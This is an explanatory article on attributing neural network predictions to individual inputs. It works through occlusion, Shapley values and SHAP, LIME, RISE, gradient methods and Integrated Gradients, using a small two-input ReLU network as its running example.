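# Attributing neural network predictions to individual inputs and checking the attributions

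## What it means to attribute a prediction to its inputs

In machine learning, attribution is the task of explaining one prediction of a trained model by giving each input a number for how much it contributed. The inputs may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review, the letters of a DNA sequence or the entries on a loan application. People usually show the numbers for an image as a heatmap laid over it, and those for a text by shading the words. A different photograph gets different numbers, even if the network gives both photographs the same label. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from interpretability, which they define as how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. They also distinguish it from explanation in general, which includes rules, concepts and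 examples.

People want such lists for practical reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, mention a clinician who needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer looking for the spurious feature behind an error. They also study lending in the United States, where lenders must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the refusal and one bank has proposed picking those reasons by their attribution scores. In each of these settings somebody will act on the list, so a wrong list can do harm.

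### The network as a function

For attribution, a trained network is a function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers as output. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network represents each token by a list of numbers. A classifier produces one score for each class, and a final step, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

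An attribution method explains a single number, the target score, which is usually the score of one class before the softmax. The probability after the softmax is less convenient because it also depends on the scores of all the other classes. A patch of fur could raise the probability of "cat" merely by lowering the score of "car".

A neural network has layers of simple units, called neurons, between its input and output. Each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. Without the non-linear function, all the layers together would compute just one weighted sum, and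 attribution would be easy.

Several other components are common in the networks that researchers try to explain. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, which produces a map of where some pattern occurs. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window of such a map. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sequence one position at a time and carries a memory along. Its gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal to control how much of it enters the memory, stays there or comes out. Attention, the central operation of the transformers behind today's language models, gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that the network computes from the input itself. Gates and attention both multiply two quantities that each depend on the input,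 and it is not obvious how to divide credit for a product between its factors. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) covers these components in more detail.

### Compared with what?

The size of a pixel's contribution is defined only relative to a comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with the case where the cause is absent. But a pixel can't be absent from a network's input, because it must have some value, and even black is a colour. They therefore use a reference input x′ to represent "nothing present". An attribution is then a list (a1, …, an) in which a_i is the contribution of x_i to the prediction f(x), relative to x′.

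Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They used all zeros for handwritten digits because that is the images' background. For DNA, they either used the expected frequencies of the four letters or averaged the results over many shuffled copies of the sequence. Others use the mean of the data, a blurred copy of the image or an example from the training set.

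The choice of baseline can completely change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey take the function f = x1·x2 at the point (1, 1), where it equals 1. Relative to (0, 0), the method they apply gives each input one half. Relative to (1, 0), only x2 differs, so x2 receives the whole change and x1 receives nothing. Both results are correct, because each explains the change from a different baseline.

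Many methods have a property called completeness, which means that the contributions add up to the difference between the target score and the score of the reference input:

a1 + a2 + … + an = f(x) − f(x′)

Where f(x′) is close to zero, the list divides up the target score. Sundararajan and colleagues value completeness most when people use the score as a number, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums, and less when only the top class matters. But completeness is a weak requirement, because it supplies only one equation for the 150,528 unknowns in the photograph above. A method could satisfy it by assigning the entire score to the top left corner. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) therefore calls for further criteria for a good division, including how each pixel's share relates to that pixel's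 effect on the score.

### Where the methods agree

For one class of functions the answer is not in doubt. Take a linear function

f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn

with a reference input of all zeros, so that f(x′) = 0. Setting x_i to zero lowers the score by w_i x_i, whatever values the other inputs have. Multiplying the slope w_i by the distance from zero to x_i gives w_i x_i again. So does adding the inputs one at a time and recording each step, and since the order makes no difference, averaging over all orders (which gives the Shapley value) changes nothing. The terms add up to f(x), so completeness holds. A bias would drop out of the difference f(x) − f(x′), and with some other reference input the contribution becomes w_i(x_i − x_i′).

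In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that five well-known methods give the same attributions on linear models. The same proposition compares the fall in the score when a group of inputs is removed with the sum of that group's attributions. For these five methods, the two match for every possible group only if the model behaves linearly. If the model is nonlinear, one number per input is too few to describe the effects of all combinations of inputs.

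### Sensitivity, change and division

The word "important" can be confusing even when applied to the inputs of a linear function. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. If the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, C is $115,000.

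If the investor has one more dollar to place, they need to know how sensitive C is to each input. The slopes are 1.05 for x1 and 10 for x2, so the dollar adds far more in x2. If the investor wants to reach $120,000, they need to know what changes would raise the result by that much. Another $500 in x2 would be enough, as would about $4,762 in x1 or a mixture of the two. If the investor wants to know where the $115,000 came from, the sum divides into $105,000 from x1 and $10,000 from x2, so x1 contributed more even though C is more sensitive to x2. Attribution, in the sense of a list of contributions, answers this last question by dividing a score into parts.

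In a network, the gradient (the slope of the target score with respect to each input) measures sensitivity. Samek and colleagues show how much this can differ from dividing the score among the inputs. For an image that the network classified as "scooter", the sensitivity map highlighted stretches of empty street. The map was correct about sensitivity, because motorbike-like shapes placed there would have raised the score. When they divided the score among the pixels instead, the scooter-like structures received the credit. Samek and several co-authors had helped to invent the dividing method, so their judgment that its maps are better deserves some caution. The distinction between the two methods doesn't depend on that judgment, because it already appears in a linear classifier, where sensitivity analysis returns |w_i| or the square of w_i for every image, while w_i x_i also depends on whether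 the feature is present.

Counterfactuals, which are altered inputs on which the network gives a different answer, show what would change the score. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a study of medical data, warns against subtracting a counterfactual from the original and treating the difference as an attribution. The difference shows which pixels changed, but some of those changes may have had little influence on the prediction. Attributions also don't show what would happen if a person's circumstances changed. Even if a low income accounts for most of an applicant's poor credit score, a pay rise might not secure the loan, since a new salary may come with a new employer and a shorter employment record, which the model also takes as inputs. Sarpong and Commey regard confusing attributions with causal effects as a major source of misreading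 in high-stakes settings.

### A network with two inputs

A single ReLU is enough to end the agreement between methods. Consider the network

f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

The network has one hidden ReLU neuron, with weights −1 and −1 and bias 1, and an output neuron with weight −1 and bias 1. The score equals x1 + x2 while that sum is below 1. Once the sum reaches 1, the ReLU outputs zero and the score stays at 1. The prediction to explain is at (1, 1), and the reference input is (0, 0).

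| x1 | x2 | 1 − x1 − x2 | After the ReLU | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Shrikumar and colleagues use essentially this network to illustrate saturation, in which a score has already reached its maximum, and Sundararajan and colleagues use a version with one input. An ordinary review classifier would behave the same way if either "superb" or "masterpiece" were enough for a full positive score and a review contained both.

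Because x2 alone would have produced the same score of 1, one could give x1 very little credit, and the same argument applies to x2. But the score rose from 0 to 1, and if we require completeness, the attributions must add up to that rise. One could also object that separate shares make no sense for inputs that can substitute for each other, and that the pair should get a single group score. All of these positions are defensible, and the formula doesn't determine which one to adopt. Every method in the following sections involves such a choice, and this network is small enough for us to see which choice each method makes.

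### The missing answer key

Nobody can inspect the whole function of a network with millions or billions of weights, as they can with two inputs and one ReLU, and a heatmap that looks right may be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which for an attribution means how well it matches what they think the evidence is. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes.

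A faithful attribution can look wrong to a person. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of X-ray images in which every picture with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on them may learn to detect the cross. A heatmap centred on the cross would then be faithful, but a doctor would probably reject it. Nor does an attribution have to be faithful to be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

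Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. If people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was right, they would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to hand-drawn labels. Some researchers have measured what share of an attribution falls inside a box that people drew around the object, but Sundararajan and colleagues found a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf also received credit, which could mean either that the method erred or that the network relied on the leaf. They report that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished errors in the method from errors in the model and from side effects of altering the image.

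*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth". It can mean the features that determine the correct label (the tumour in the X-ray case) or the features that influence the model's prediction (the cross). Faithfulness concerns the second meaning. For real datasets, Domeniconi and colleagues call this second kind of ground truth "fundamentally ill-defined", because it depends on what the particular network has learned.

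In its absence, researchers have proposed many substitutes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 measures of explanation quality, in 41 families, with no consensus among them. Shanklin and colleagues took three existing measures of faithfulness and proved that any two of them can rank a pair of explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. They argue that "faithful" is incompletely specified, because an evaluator still has to decide what the explanation claims about the model and which comparisons are relevant to that claim. The two-input network supports their view, because the correct list of contributions depends on a choice even though we know the function. For a real photograph or paragraph, nobody knows the correct list, so researchers either build artificial tasks in which they know which inputs matter or remove inputs and observe how the score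 changes.

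## Removing inputs one at a time and in groups

A simple way to find out whether an input matters is to take it away and run the network again. This is occlusion, and it needs no access to the network's weights. For an image it goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the original image and record the target score.
2. Cover one patch with a neutral value, such as grey.
3. Run the network on the altered image.
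4. Record how far the score fell, uncover the patch and move on to the next one.

If U is the patch, its contribution is

a_U = f(x) − f(x with U replaced)

The number is positive if the patch supported the class and negative if removing the patch raised the score. The procedure is called leave-one-out when U is a single input and the removal is repeated for every input.

### Images, words and DNA

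Zeiler and Fergus (2013) applied the procedure to image networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to test whether a classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. As *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes it, a grey square moves across the image in fixed steps, and the resulting changes in output form a heatmap. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, although the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to the text on the car. A part of the image can therefore strongly activate the network without being the part that most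 affects the score. Zeiler and Fergus recorded probabilities after the softmax, so some of the drop for the dog may reflect a rise in the score for the ball.

The natural unit to remove from text is the word. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film-review sentences and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label (the logarithm of its probability). They compared a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sentence in both directions. "Masterpiece" scored 3.3 in the plain network, 32 in the LSTM and 104 in the bidirectional one. Li and colleagues suggest that the gates in LSTMs help a network focus on such words. These scores need careful comparison, though, because a relative change divides by the original log-likelihood. That value is close to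 zero when a network is almost certain of the correct label, so confidence alone can produce enormous scores.

Some words had negative scores. Erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" improved the bidirectional LSTM's prediction of the correct label, strongly positive. Li and colleagues used such cases to find where the networks make mistakes, for instance on irony and on sentiment words that only describe the plot. They also trained a second model to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. This search does not measure how much each word in the set contributes.

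In DNA, researchers usually replace each letter with each of the other three in turn, a procedure called in silico mutagenesis. They now use it to study AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that takes about a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, including how active each gene is. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) examined a leukaemia mutation in which a few inserted letters switch on a gene called TAL1. In the normal sequence, no single-letter change within 40 letters of the site had a predicted effect on the gene. In the mutated sequence, the same analysis picked out a binding site for the protein MYB, which earlier experiments had identified. It also picked out a second pattern nearby that had a substantial effect on the prediction with the insertion and none without it. An input's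 contribution therefore depends on the rest of the sequence.

Occlusion needs one forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) for each input, plus one for the original. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 positions, and Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* that occluding an image pixel by pixel can take several hours. Occluding patches of 10 by 10 pixels instead reduces the number of runs to about 500 but gives a coarser map. AlphaGenome needs less than a second per mutation on a modern chip, but a sequence of a million DNA letters has three million possible single-letter mutations, which would take about five weeks at one per second. Avsec and colleagues apply the method to much shorter stretches, in one case only 20 letters long.

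Removing a group of inputs together takes less computation than removing them one at a time, and it gives a single score for the whole group. *The Dark Regulome* (2026) does this for DNA by replacing a whole annotated element with the symbol N, which stands for an unknown letter. It records the change in how well a DNA language model predicts the letters within 10,000 positions of the gene's starting point.

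### What can "removed" mean?

A removed input needs a replacement. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, analysed 26 explanation methods that rely on removal and found more than ten ways of removing an input. Some methods replace it with zero or another fixed value, such as grey or the average of the data, and some blur the region. In text, one can delete the word, though this changes the position of later words. Other methods replace the input with values drawn from the data, either from any example or only from examples that match the remaining inputs.

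The two-input network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) shows how the choice changes the score. Its inputs are two neighbouring pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white. Both pixels are white, so the score is 1, and we remove both.

| Meaning of "removed" | What the network receives | Score left | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | (½, ½) | 1 | 0 |
| Blur, with each pixel set to the average of the two | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
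| Draw from data where all four black-and-white pairs are equally common | each of the four pairs | ¾ on average | ¼ |
| Draw from data where the two pixels always match | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | ½ on average | ½ |

With mid-grey, the two pixels still add up to 1, which is enough for the full score. Blurring doesn't change two pixels that are already equal. Covert and colleagues point out the same weakness in real photographs, where a blur leaves large smooth objects such as mountains in place. The two kinds of draw differ only in the data they come from.

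Each of these replacements may also produce an out-of-distribution input. A network that has never seen a photograph with a grey square may respond to the square itself. Deletion and insertion curves, discussed later, have the same problem. One remedy is to fill the gap with plausible content from a generative model. Covert and colleagues report that Agarwal and Nguyen did this for several existing methods in 2019 and saw improvements on numerous measures. Another remedy is to hide inputs at random during training, so that the network learns to treat a zero as a missing input. It is also possible to train a separate network for every set of inputs, but then the scores come from networks other than the one we set out to explain.

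### When one input can stand in for another

Suppose that we settle on zero as the replacement. Leave-one-out on the two-input network then gives

a1 = f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0

a2 = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 1 − 1 = 0

Yet removing both inputs costs the entire score, f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1. According to leave-one-out, nothing in the input matters. The review that contains both "superb" and "masterpiece" has the same problem. Covert and colleagues warn that whole groups of correlated inputs can end up with contributions near zero in this way, however important the group is. (Occlusion also fails on an artificial subtraction task, which comes up later among the tests with known answers.)

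Build-up instead starts from the reference input and puts back a single part. This gives f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 1 for x1 and the same for x2, so the contributions now add up to 2 although the score rose by only 1. For the function x1·x2, where both inputs are necessary, the results are reversed, with leave-one-out giving 1 for each input and build-up giving 0. Leave-one-out measures an input's effect only when all the others are present, and build-up only when none of them is.

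### Averaging over all orders

We can fix this by also considering the situations in between. We start from the reference input and restore the inputs one at a time, crediting each with the change in the score when it is restored. The first of x1 and x2 to be restored raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. The changes add up to f(x) − f(x′) in either order, so completeness holds, but the first input gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each input ½.

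This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s for dividing the winnings of a group of players who cooperate. For the general formula, let v(S) be the score when the inputs in the set S keep their values and the others are absent. With n inputs,

a_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is what input i adds when the members of S are already there. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly those members come before i, because they can arrive in |S|! different orders and the inputs after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. For the two-input network both weights are ½, so a1 = ½·1 + ½·0 = ½.

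The Shapley value has four properties:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to v(all inputs) − v(no inputs), which is completeness under another name.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every set receive the same contribution.
- Dummy: an input that adds nothing to any set receives zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each input's contribution is the sum of its contributions to those two.

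No other way of dividing the score has all four properties. We can show this by measuring every score relative to that of the reference input and defining the synergy of a set of inputs as what the set adds beyond the synergies of its smaller subsets. In the two-input network, x1 and x2 each have a synergy of 1, and the pair has a synergy of −1 because together the inputs produce 1 rather than 2. Suppose a score consists of a single synergy, which appears only when all the members of its set are present. By the dummy property, inputs outside the set get nothing. By symmetry, the members get equal shares, and by efficiency, those shares add up to the synergy. Every score is a sum of such single-synergy scores, so by additivity, an input's total share is the sum of its shares of each synergy. Here x1 gets 1 from its own synergy and half of the pair's −1, for a total of ½.

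Synergies also explain the failures above. Leave-one-out gives an input the full synergy of every set that contains it (1 − 1 = 0), and build-up gives it only its own synergy (1).

| | Either input is enough: 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) | Both are necessary: x1·x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Build-up | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Both removed together | 1 | 1 |

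Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete of these summaries, because it divides the whole score and takes interactions into account. Two of the three had helped to make it popular in machine learning. Averaging loses some of the information in the table, since Shapley values of ½ and ½ don't show whether one input would have been enough or both were necessary. Comparing the leave-one-out and build-up results does show this. The four properties also don't specify how to remove an input. If mid-grey is the replacement, every set of inputs in the two-input network scores 1, so both Shapley values are 0.

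### Estimating the average from a sample

Each input is either present or absent, so n inputs form 2^n sets, and the exact formula uses the network's score on every set. This takes 4 runs for the two-input network and about a million for 20 inputs. For a photograph divided into 50 regions, a computer doing a thousand runs per second would take more than 35,000 years.

Sampling avoids most of this work. The method restores the inputs one at a time in a random order, records how much each one changes the output, and repeats this with new random orders. Each input's average change approaches its Shapley value as the number of orders grows, and the typical error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number. In the two-input network, every order gives contributions of either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so after 100 random orders the estimate for x1 is typically within about 0.05 of ½.

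Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed another approach in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the name SHAP for Shapley values applied to a model's predictions. Their KernelSHAP treats the problem as a regression. Describe each set by a row of ones and zeros z, with z_i = 1 if input i is present, and look for the additive formula

g(z) = a0 + a1·z1 + … + an·zn

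that comes closest to the real scores, in the sense of the smallest weighted sum of squared errors. The weight of a set with k members is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the coefficients a1 to an are exactly the Shapley values. For the empty set and the full set the weight is infinite, which forces the formula to match both scores and so guarantees completeness. Among ten inputs, a set with one member weighs 70 times as much as a set with five, since scores near the two extremes say most about individual inputs.

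In the two-input network, the infinite weights require a0 = 0 and a1 + a2 = 1. Under these constraints, the formula comes closest to the network's score of 1 for each input alone when a1 = a2 = ½. It then predicts ½ where the network gives 1, and this error measures how far the network is from additive.

In practice, one runs the network on a sample of the sets and fits the regression to the results. Lundberg and Lee found that this takes fewer runs than sampling orders to reach similar accuracy, because every run helps estimate all the coefficients at once. For models built from decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to avoid a running time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

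KernelSHAP adapts an older method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME divides an image into regions of similar pixels, replaces random selections of these regions, runs the network on each altered image and fits an additive formula to the scores. The fit gives more weight to altered images close to the original, and a penalty keeps the formula simple. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are chosen by judgement and do not in general produce Shapley values, so completeness can fail. Covert and colleagues showed that if the fit gives weight only to the full set and the sets with one input missing, and has no penalty, it reproduces leave-one-out.

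RISE also removes inputs at random but doesn't fit a formula. It keeps each region with probability ½, runs the network many times and gives each region the average score of the runs in which it was present. Each input of the two-input network gets (1 + 1)/2 = 1. A third input with no effect would get ¾, the average score over all combinations of the other two. RISE scores are therefore useful for ranking the regions of one image, but they can't serve as shares of the network's score for that image. Subtracting the average score of the runs in which the region was absent would fix this, giving ½, ½ and 0.

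### Should the replacements fit the remaining inputs?

For tables of data, such as medical records or loan applications, researchers usually replace an absent input with values from other people, but they disagree about which people to use. In the marginal version, v(S) is the average score when the absent values come from anyone in the data. In the conditional version, they come only from people whose other values match those still present. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions give the same v(S) only if the inputs are independent.

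The marginal and conditional versions disagree even on a very simple function. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses f(x1, x2) = x1, where x2 has no effect but is correlated with x1 in the data. Suppose each input is 0 or 1 equally often and the two match nine times out of ten. At (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above its average, and the marginal version attributes all of that to x1 and none to x2. The conditional version assigns Shapley values of 0.3 to x1 and 0.2 to x2, because knowing that x2 = 1 raises the expected value of x1 from 0.5 to 0.9.

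Supporters of the marginal version regard that 0.2 as a mistake. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) argues that an attribution should measure what happens when we set an input to some value, and that setting x2 changes nothing here. On this view, the conditional version treats correlation as causation and should not be used when inputs are correlated. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues show the same effect on health-survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The conditional version also gave credit to body mass index, which was not in the model.

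The other side objects that marginal draws can create impossible inputs. A draw can combine the waist of a very large person with the body mass index of a very thin one, and the score for somebody who could not exist is little evidence of how the model behaves on real people. Covert and colleagues add that if f(x) estimates the chance of a disease given everything known about a patient, then the estimate from fewer facts should be the average of f over patients who share those facts. They proved that only this conditional average is consistent with the actual distribution of the data. Even credit for an unused input can be informative, because a lender may have left a protected characteristic out of a model whose scores still track it through correlated inputs.

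Chen and colleagues think that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. In one experiment they ranked each loan applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones to their average. The predicted risk of default fell far more when they used the marginal ranking than when they used the conditional one. This was nearly inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value is exactly the change that this operation produces. In a second experiment they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Here they found more of the 40 with the conditional ranking, but their aim was to learn about the genes, and the model was only a means to do so. When the aim is to divide a particular network's output among its inputs, the case for the marginal version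 is stronger, provided that the network behaves sensibly on odd combinations of inputs.

People use the name SHAP for both versions. Lundberg and Lee defined it with the conditional average, but because that is hard to compute, they then assumed independent inputs, which turns it into the marginal average. Their software also uses the marginal version by default. For images, occlusion, LIME and RISE simplify further by using a fixed replacement. Covert and colleagues show that replacing an input with its average value can be justified as an approximation to the conditional version if the inputs are independent and the network is linear, but they concede that this rarely holds. In the two-pixel example, the pixels are independent because the four pairs are equally common, but the average input (½, ½) scores 1, while the average score is ¾.

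## Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The gradient takes far less computation than occlusion or Shapley values. For each input x_i, it contains the slope ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which the target score changes when x_i changes very slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Backpropagation, which training also uses to adjust the weights, computes the slopes for all 150,528 numbers in a photograph in one backward pass. This takes roughly as much computation as one or two ordinary runs.

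On its own, the gradient measures sensitivity, like the 1.05 and the 10 in the investor's example. Researchers often plot its absolute values as a heatmap, called a saliency map. To estimate contributions instead, we multiply each slope by the distance between the input and its reference value. If the slopes at x stayed the same all the way to the reference input x′, then

f(x) − f(x′) = Σ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

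When the reference input is all zeros, each term is x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, and the method is called gradient × input. For a linear function, each term is w_i x_i.

In most networks the slopes do change along the way, and in the two-input network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) this makes the estimate wrong. At (1, 1) the ReLU receives −1 and outputs zero, and it would still output zero if either input changed slightly. Both slopes are therefore 0, and gradient × input gives 0 for both inputs, although the score has risen from 0 to 1. Leave-one-out also gave 0 for both, but only because either input alone keeps the score at 1. Gradient × input fails even when there is no second input, as in the version that Sundararajan and colleagues use, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 it gives 0, while occlusion gives the correct answer of 1.

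The bias causes this problem. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the inputs doubles the score, and for such functions the terms x_i · ∂f/∂x_i add up exactly to f(x). Sarpong and Commey write that gradient × input satisfies completeness only when f is linear, but that condition is slightly too strict.

Gradients are also noisy. In a deep network, the slope for a pixel can differ sharply between two images that look identical, so the heatmaps tend to be speckled. In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Sarpong and Commey show that this average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed network, whose score at x is the average of f over noisy copies of x. This is not true of the common variant that averages absolute values. Smoothing does little about saturation, however. In the two-input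 network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each input produces average slopes of only about 0.08, because the score is still rising at only about 8% of the noisy copies. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is still rising at practically none of them.

### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, uses the slopes at every point between the reference input and x. It follows the straight path

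γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1

For a photograph and a black reference input, this is the same picture growing steadily brighter. Let g(α) = f(γ(α)) be the score along the way. Each input moves at the constant speed x_i − x′_i, so by the chain rule

g′(α) = Σ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i(γ(α))

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the sum term by term gives

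f(x) − f(x′) = Σ (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(γ(α)) dα

The contribution of input i is its term in this sum:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(γ(α)) dα

Completeness needs no further proof, since the method consists of splitting up a sum that already equals f(x) − f(x′).

In the two-input network, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α). The score is 2α until α reaches ½ and stays at 1 afterwards. Both slopes are 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so each integral is ½ and each input gets an attribution of ½.

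The Shapley values were also ½ and ½, but the two methods agree here only because the inputs are equal. The table gives each input's share of the rise in the score for other cases, all with (0, 0) as the reference input.

| Function | Input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) | (1, 1) | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) | (1, 3) | ¼ and ¾ | ½ and ½ |
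| min(x1, x2) | (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| x1¹⁰⁰ · x2 | (2, 2) | 100/101 and 1/101 | ½ and ½ |

At (1, 3), x2 grows three times as fast as x1 along the path, so it supplies three quarters of the sum that saturates the ReLU. The minimum always equals x1 on this path, so integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit. The Shapley value splits the credit because neither input raises the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give the minimum example, concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". The last row comes from *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), who call the equal split naive because evaluating the function means multiplying by x1 a hundred times and by x2 once.

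### Computing the integral

Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a large network, so in practice one replaces it with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

With m = 1 and a zero reference input, this is gradient × input. With m = 10, the two-input network has a slope of 1 at the first four points and 0 at the other six (software normally sets a ReLU's slope to 0 at its kink). Each input gets 0.4, so the total is 0.8, which is 0.2 less than the score. With m = 100, each input gets 0.49 and the gap shrinks to 0.02.

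This gap is a useful check on the arithmetic, because f(x) − f(x′) takes only two runs of the network to compute. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though an LSTM translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend adding steps until the gap is small. A small gap doesn't guarantee that each contribution is accurate, since an overestimate for one input can cancel an underestimate for another. It also doesn't show whether the reference input was a sensible choice.

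The proof also has a gap, because networks with ReLUs and max-pooling have points where the gradient does not exist. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out that such points may cover the whole path even if they are rare overall. For example, max(x1, x2) has no gradient on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients is undefined for that path. They proved completeness for functions whose steepness is bounded, provided that the gradient exists almost everywhere on the path itself. Exact ties along an entire path are unlikely in a photograph, but they can occur in flat regions where neighbouring pixels are equal.

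Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients mainly to find faults in networks. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, the name "charles" received credit for a yes/no prediction. In a chemistry network, several atoms of one molecule received identical attributions although they had bonds to different atoms. The researchers inspected the network and confirmed that a flaw in its architecture made all atoms of the same type with the same numbers of bonds contribute identically. Inspecting the network in this way gives better evidence for an attribution than a heatmap that looks right.

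### The axioms

Instead of relying on experiments, Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method by axioms, properties that they think every attribution method should have. Besides completeness, they list five:

- Sensitivity: if x and x′ differ in a single input and their scores differ, that input receives a non-zero contribution.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions.
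- Linearity: this extends the additivity of the Shapley value to weighted sums of scores.
- Dummy: as with the Shapley value, an input that has no effect receives zero.
- Symmetry: if swapping two inputs never changes the score, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in x′, they receive equal contributions.

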